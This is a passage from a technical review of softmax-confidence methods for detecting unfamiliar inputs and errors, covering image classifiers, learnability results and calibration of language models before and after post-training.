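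At that threshold, the detector barely separates SNLI from in-distribution data. However, SNLI uses the same three-way task as the training data, so BART may well have been answering correctly. Accepting those sentences is a failure only if the detector is supposed to flag any change of source. QNLI is better evidence for the objection because its task is different.

### The oracle test

Li and colleagues train a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector has no labelled sample of the unfamiliar inputs it will meet, so they treat the oracle's performance as the best that any detector could achieve with those features. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was over 5 percentage points short of 100%, and they consider this shortfall an error that no method can remove.

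The Mahalanobis detector could in principle outperform the linear oracle that is meant to set its upper limit. Suppose one feature is always near 0 for familiar inputs and near −3 or 3, equally often, for unfamiliar ones. A linear score based on this feature has an AUROC of 50%, while the distance from 0 separates the groups perfectly. The Mahalanobis detector measures a distance of this kind.

There is little evidence on how much this matters in practice. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, compared linear and non-linear classifiers trained in the same way as the oracle. Across 264 settings, the linear classifiers had an average AUROC of 54.3% and the non-linear ones 54.2%. The flat boundary was evidently not the main obstacle there, but the comparison is weak evidence about photographs because both results were so close to guessing.

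The remaining error is also specific to one network's last layer, and another network may do better. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on ImageNet-OOD with EVA02-L, a large vision transformer. The best detector reached an AUROC of 96.2% without being fitted to any unfamiliar examples. But EVA02-L had an advantage, because its earlier training included ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD photographs come. Li and colleagues had noticed the same improvement in detection with other models trained on that collection.

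The gap between the oracle and real detectors is stronger evidence for the objection, because one cannot tell from familiar data alone which features to use. When Li and colleagues kept the 32 directions that best detected ImageNet-OOD, textures and wildlife photographs became harder to detect.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 settings with documents, text and images. A linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs had AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and detectors fitted only to familiar data did worse. The widest gap reported in detail was for a newsgroup on Mac hardware that was left out of training. The linear classifier reached 88.2% on it, and the detectors reached 51% to 60%. The classifier used measurements of how the network responds when some of its parts are switched off, so this test isn't an exact repeat of the one on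 last-layer features.

Balachandran also traced one detector's low AUROC, 32.6% on office memos, to a flawed test. The test counted the memos as unfamiliar, although the network had trained on them. After Balachandran deleted the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

### Testing the remedies

Li and colleagues examined the usual remedies, starting with outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a large set of unrelated images. It improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most unfamiliar datasets, though not of handwritten digits. But accuracy fell by more than 10 points on corrupted images and on photographs of the same classes from other collections, which users may need the classifier to handle. The experiment used one network design and one set of outliers, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

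They also tried adding a class for everything else, training a network on keyboards, porcupines and a third class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the third class, but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to porcupines. Cups and skyscrapers are a very small sample of everything else. Rashid and colleagues trained their extra class on a far more varied set, and it worked well in their realistic tests. An extra class can therefore work if the outliers used in training are varied enough to resemble those that arrive later.

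Li and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods have fewer settings of the weights to average over as the amount of familiar data grows. With unlimited data, only one setting would remain, and uncertainty about the weights would vanish for every input, including dogs.

The approximation from the section on networks designed to lose confidence shows the effect. Suppose a two-class network gives a dog an average logit gap of 5, with a variance inversely proportional to the amount of data.

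| Familiar data | Variance of the gap | Confidence on the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Original amount | 100 | 0.69 |
| 10 times as much | 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 times as much | 1 | 0.99 |

Li and colleagues observed this with a Bayesian last layer trained on airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached that of a single network.

The argument assumes that familiar data eventually determine every weight. If a feature is always zero on familiar inputs, its weight never affects their loss, so no amount of familiar data can determine it. An unfamiliar input that activates this feature would still get an uncertain prediction. Bayesian uncertainty therefore disappears only in the directions in weight space that familiar data constrain, though these may be the directions that matter when a dog activates similar features to a truck.

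Li and colleagues accept that pre-training on many classes helps. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests, the best detector for a residual network trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes accepted 64.1% of ImageNet-OOD, compared with 18.8% for EVA02-L. Later training can undo some of the benefit. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a DINOv2 model on images of a single kind. Its features came to vary along fewer directions, and it tended to accept more unfamiliar images as training went on.

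Training without labels can also leave a detector unable to recognise new classes. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, consider networks trained on another task, such as matching altered copies of the same photograph. They prove that if the labels are independent of everything the task requires, and the network keeps only what the task requires, then its features contain no information about the labels. No detector using those features could recognise a new class. In their example, the classes were facial expressions, and the network responded little to eyebrows and mouths. Real networks don't discard information so completely, but the result suggests that any training task, not only classification, can leave out features that a later detector needs.

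### Errors or novelty

Many users mainly want to avoid wrong answers, whether or not the input is new. Let $q$ be the probability that an input belongs to none of the taught classes, and let $c$ be the classifier's confidence, assumed to be accurate when one of those classes does apply. The probability of a wrong answer is then

$$q + (1-q)(1-c)$$

When new classes are so rare that $q$ is almost zero for every input, the error probability is close to $1 - c$, and confidence is the right score. When new classes are common, confidence can be badly misleading. For example, a familiar image with a confidence of 0.5 has an error probability of 0.5, but a dog that the classifier calls a truck with a confidence of 0.98 has an error probability of 0.902 if $q$ is 0.9.

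This reply narrows the objection without removing it, because calling a dog a truck is an error as well as a failure to notice something new. It also changes how to judge the ImageNet photographs with several valid labels. Low confidence on them is useful if only one label counts as correct, since the classifier is then more likely to be wrong, but rejecting them is mostly a waste if any valid label counts.

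*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that when training data is mislabelled, some mistakes on familiar inputs get the same low-confidence scores as unfamiliar inputs. This overlap is a problem for someone collecting examples of new classes for the next round of training, but it does no harm if a person will check both kinds of input.

Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty on images that many people had labelled. They focused on epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. The methods ranked differently at detecting unfamiliar inputs than at finding avoidable errors, and some that did best on one task did worst on another. Paplhám and colleagues conclude that researchers should state which decision an uncertainty estimate is meant to support.

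Other work from 2026 acknowledges the objection but still uses the test. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) cites Li and colleagues on known limitations, but finds that differences between methods show up more readily in detecting unfamiliar inputs than in rejecting likely errors. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) repeats Li and colleagues' argument and still reports detection results, alongside other measures. *probly* (2026), a software library for estimating uncertainty, describes detection as a standard test of epistemic uncertainty. A good result on this test may be useful, but it doesn't establish that a method measures lack of knowledge in general.

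### When detection is learnable

Learnability theory studies whether any method could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs, given enough familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones. In 2022, Fang and colleagues proved that no method can without restrictions on what the unfamiliar inputs can be. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, worked out several restrictions that make detection possible.

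Even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, they could be arbitrarily close, and no number of familiar examples is enough to determine whether inputs in the gaps between those examples are familiar or unfamiliar.

Detection becomes learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than a known distance $\tau$ apart. A detector can then accept any input within $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it accepts nearly every familiar one. If the familiar inputs also fit inside a region of known size, one can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Assuming smooth densities instead of a gap can also make detection learnable.

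The number of examples could be enormous. An interval of length 10 contains 10 cells with sides of length 1, while a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 10 contains $10^{100}$ such cells. If familiar inputs filled that cube, no realistic training set could cover it. Real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, which may be why detectors do better in practice than the worst case suggests.

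These results show that familiar data can sometimes be enough to detect unfamiliar inputs. They don't show that confidence is a reliable detector, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs must be separate in whatever space the detector uses. Photographs of dogs and trucks are easy to tell apart, but their features can overlap in a network trained only on cars and trucks.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves another impossibility result. For almost any single score, other input distributions produce exactly the same spread of scores, so the score can't detect them. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the proof constructs these distributions by changing how common some familiar inputs are relative to others with the same score. For example, it might make one breed of dog more common and another rarer, but a detector of new classes need not flag any of those dogs.

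### Naming the alternatives

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested what happens when a classifier can give an answer outside the classes it was trained on. They ran eight vision-language models that, like CLIP, compare an image with class names on their hard set of ImageNet photographs.

Ordinary softmax confidence divides the match with the best name by the total for all the taught names. The alternative score uses a second list of names for things outside the taught classes. If $a(x,t)$ is the exponentiated match between image $x$ and name $t$, the score is

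$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{taught}} a(x,t)}{\sum_{\text{taught}} a(x,t) + \sum_{\text{other}} a(x,t)}$$

An image that matches one of the other names better than any taught name gets a low score. The models and their features stayed the same, and only the second list changed.

| Second list of names | Unfamiliar images accepted, average of eight models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| None, best ordinary score | 77.8% | 71.8% |
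| Dictionary words far from the taught classes | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| Close relatives of each taught class, suggested by a language model | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| The correct names of the unfamiliar objects | 13.8% | 6.0% |

The detector in the last row relies on knowing the answers, so it can't be used in practice. But its result shows that these models' features contain most of the information needed, even for images that human checkers had once mislabelled. The ordinary scores failed largely because they compared each image only with the classes the model was taught, as Li and colleagues' argument would predict. Suggesting closely related classes recovers part of the loss, but someone still has to guess which unfamiliar things will turn up.

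## Softmax confidence in language models, 2020 to 2026

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. Given a text $x$, it computes a softmax over the whole vocabulary, often tens of thousands of tokens. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of an answer $y$ with $n$ tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step:

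$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A CIFAR-10 network has no correct label for a picture of an apple because none of its ten classes is "apple". A language model can output the name of almost anything, as well as "I don't know". A question is unfamiliar to the model when the training text contained little about the subject, even though some sequence of tokens would answer it correctly.

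### One meaning, many wordings

In a multiple-choice test, a single letter carries the whole answer, so its probability serves as the model's confidence. Free answers are harder to score. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that could name the capital of France in several ways. Suppose its probabilities are as follows:

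| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.40 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.30 |
| "The capital of France is Paris" | 0.25 |
| "Rome" | 0.05 |

No single wording has a probability above 0.40, but the wordings that answer "Paris" add up to 0.95. The token probabilities are low mainly because the answer can be phrased in several ways, and there is little uncertainty about the answer itself.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem for tests that score the full text of each option. If "computer" is an option and "PC" isn't, "PC" still takes some of the probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out when this can't change the prediction. If the two best options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, all other strings share 0.2, which is too little to close the gap of 0.4. The competition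 can still lower the confidence in the winning option.

The method in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how evenly the probability is spread over the groups. In the example, the groups would have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. *The First Token Knows* (2026) avoids repeated sampling by measuring the spread at the first token of the answer's content. This takes much less computation, but a split among the three openings "Paris", "It's" and "The" would still register as uncertainty.

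Longer answers also tend to get lower probabilities, because more token probabilities are multiplied together. Researchers often correct for this by taking the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product for an answer of $n$ tokens. The correction can hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. If a model gives the first token of a three-token name a probability of 0.86 and the other two a probability of 1, the geometric mean is 0.95.

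### Pre-trained classifiers in 2020

None of this affects a language model turned into an ordinary classifier with fixed labels. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained such classifiers to label short film reviews positive or negative, then applied the baseline to five sets of unfamiliar text, including newsgroup posts, image captions and sentences from a translation dataset.

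| Model | Accuracy on film reviews | AUROC, newsgroup posts | AUROC, average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, which ignores word order | 80.6% | 17% | 54.2% |
| Recurrent network on word2vec word vectors | 87.5% | 44% | 49.3% |
| Convolutional network on GloVe word vectors | 84.8% | 64% | 72.5% |
| BERT Base, a pre-trained transformer | 91.9% | 83% | 88.1% |
| RoBERTa, a pre-trained transformer | 95.6% | 90% | 88.7% |

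Older kinds of model, which had done well in some of the 2016 text experiments, were often more confident about unfamiliar newsgroup posts than about familiar film reviews. Pre-training helped a great deal, but many errors remained. With a larger version of BERT, a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar texts also flagged 30.5% of the film reviews, compared with 88.4% for the bag-of-words model.

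Neither higher accuracy nor the amount of text can fully explain the improvement. The recurrent network was more accurate than the convolutional one but much worse at detection. The GloVe word vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens, while BERT's pre-training used about 3 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that varied data and the pre-training task itself might both contribute, but they did not test either explanation.

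### Chat models on multiple-choice questions

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested the baseline's other use, detecting errors, in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*. They asked 14 chat models 21,407 questions from five datasets, with two phrasings of each question, and recorded the softmax probability of the letter each model chose. The probabilities were consistently too high, but for most models they still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

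| Model | Accuracy | AUROC for errors, confidence | AUROC for errors, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% | 63.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% | not available |

Across the 14 models, accuracy correlated with AUROC (0.83) but not significantly with calibration error. Plaut and colleagues expected ranking, but not calibration, to improve as models became more capable. They were extrapolating from a small group of models, several from the same families and all now old. Confidence did better than the maximum logit in ten of the twelve models where the two could be compared, which agrees with the results on image classifiers' errors.

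The researchers used only 20 labelled questions to choose a threshold below which a model would decline to answer. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one −2 and declining 0. The threshold raised Llama 3 70B's score per 100 questions from 35.2 to 46.5, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 1.7 to 27.0.

Plaut and colleagues wanted models to notice unfamiliar situations, but they tested only whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and a model can be wrong about familiar material. The detector did worst on WinoGrande, whose questions are about ambiguous pronouns in everyday sentences, with an average AUROC of 57.9%.

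### What post-training does to calibration

A base model has learned only to predict the next token in its training text. Companies turn it into a chat model through post-training, which can include supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning that rewards good answers.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly all cases, whatever their size, when one adds up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning. Many post-trained models were not well calibrated, and most of those were overconfident. The study ran over 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, sampling 50 answers per question.

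Their explanation is that cross-entropy penalises miscalibration. Suppose a model puts 70% on its favoured meaning for a group of questions and is right on 60% of them. If we count only whether the favoured meaning is right, the average loss is 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, so training should find this improvement if it is easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain. Their explanation also relies on the plausible assumption that training finds these improvements.

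The same loss made image classifiers overconfident once they had fitted every training label. A base model probably avoids this because many different words can follow the same opening, so it can't predict every next token correctly.

Preference training brings the incentive back. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, the loss for a pair of answers is

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta \Delta}\right)$$

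where $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\Delta$ measures how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Apart from the constant, this is the loss from the one-weight example, which falls forever as the weight grows. In a comparison of three related Mistral models, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the DPO model was badly calibrated, while the base model and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better.

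*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the effect on newer models with multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It also tested whether the chat format, which marks who is speaking, was the cause. The table gives calibration error over all four options, not just the chosen one.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
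|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6% | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0% | 11.3% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% |

Post-training raised accuracy in every model, but added an average of 13.1 points to calibration error. The chat format added another 2.7 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked each post-trained model whether an answer was true. The probability of "true" was 15.8 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own reply than when it appeared in the user's message.

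Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, looked at the errors that a confidence threshold would miss. They put about 22,000 factual questions to five pairs of base and post-trained models and counted the wrong answers with a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. Post-training multiplied these errors by 10 to 35. Such ratios are unstable because the base models made so few. For Qwen3-8B, the ratio was 35 in the main test and 10 in another. The counts also give a steadier measure, the share of answers above the threshold that were wrong:

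| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.7% | 23.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 3.2% | 10.5% |

A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of these answers. All of the base models and none of the post-trained models meet this standard. The geometric mean may exaggerate the change, because a chat model gets a higher average when it puts a doubtful name in a predictable sentence. When three of the post-trained models received the same plain prompts as the base models, they still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors.

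Huang and colleagues blame the endless incentive in preference training for overconfidence. When they trained a Mistral model for ten passes through preference data, the gap between its two largest logits grew from 3.61 to 4.51, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. With the incentive capped, accuracy stayed at 47.6% and the model made 1,480 confident errors instead of 2,137. But calibration error still rose from 27.9% to 36.3%, so the growing gap can't be the whole cause. In Qwen3-8B, the gap did not grow uncontrollably even without a cap.

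Other results suggest that calibration depends more on the training objective than on post-training itself. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared three ways of fine-tuning one Qwen3 model on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration, while reinforcement learning and DPO did not. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found the most overconfidence when the reward depended only on correctness. Rewards based on the Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and the outcome, gave good calibration. Benchmark scoring can also encourage overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point more on average.

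Written-out reasoning makes confidence harder to calibrate, because a model may be unable to predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident on school mathematics when they reasoned first. Their most common answer was nearly always right, though often far from unanimous. Post-training can also make confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that wrong chains of reasoning from a distilled Qwen model could get higher confidence than right ones, and that selecting answers by confidence made the results worse.

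### A default learned from unfamiliar examples

Fine-tuning also affects what a model answers when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that it falls back on a blind guess suited to the fine-tuning questions that were themselves unfamiliar:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

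Here $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for question $i$, and $P$ is a single distribution over answers that does not depend on the question. The optimal constant solution, the earlier idea of a default output, minimises the loss over all the training data. But a pre-trained model can already handle the familiar questions, so only the unfamiliar ones affect its default output.

Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B several times and changing only the targets for unfamiliar questions. They judged a question unfamiliar if the pre-trained model did badly on it. As new questions became less familiar, the answers moved towards the matching default. If a model reached its default completely, its confidence would be as follows:

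| Targets for unfamiliar fine-tuning questions | Default answer | Confidence at the default |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D equally often | Any letter | 0.25 |
| Half B, half C | B or C | 0.50 |
| "I don't know" | "I don't know" | Close to 1 |

The last model's high confidence would do no harm, because its answer is "I don't know." As a control, the researchers trained another model with the same number of "I don't know" targets, but spread them across both familiar and unfamiliar questions. That model's tendency to say "I don't know" didn't depend on how familiar a question was.

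Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. When a right answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3, a random guess among four options scored −1.75 on average. Models learned to guess on unfamiliar questions if declining also scored −3, and to decline if it scored 0.

This is strong evidence that the targets control the default, at least in one fairly small model. The evidence about unfamiliarity itself is weaker, because a pre-trained model can also do badly on a question that is familiar but difficult.

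### Few tests of unfamiliar inputs

Most newer work on token probabilities tests only whether they can detect errors. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) list 48 methods based on these probabilities and classify all of them as aimed at correctness. The list includes Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, although detecting unfamiliar inputs was one of its two original purposes.

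The studies by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues also test only errors. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. This comes closer to unfamiliar inputs, but they did not test whether confidence could separate obscure subjects from well-known ones.

A paper can report "out-of-distribution" results without testing whether confidence detects unfamiliar inputs. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model's confidence on mathematics and tests it on trivia and science questions, which it calls out-of-distribution. It measures whether confidence still matches accuracy and separates right answers from wrong ones on the new subjects, but not whether confidence reveals that the subject has changed.

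*Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) tests whether uncertainty scores can detect unfamiliar inputs, using them to separate one set of science questions from medical and legal ones. But a medical question may be familiar to a model pre-trained on medical text, in which case flagging it would serve little purpose. Li and colleagues' language-inference test used a classifier with three fixed labels, and most unfamiliar text passed the threshold.

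*AP-OOD* (2026) explains that many methods from image classification don't transfer directly to text generators because they assume a classifier, which a text generator lacks. Its example of an unfamiliar input is a cooking recipe given to a model trained to summarise news. The recipe still has a correct summary, and the model may write it.
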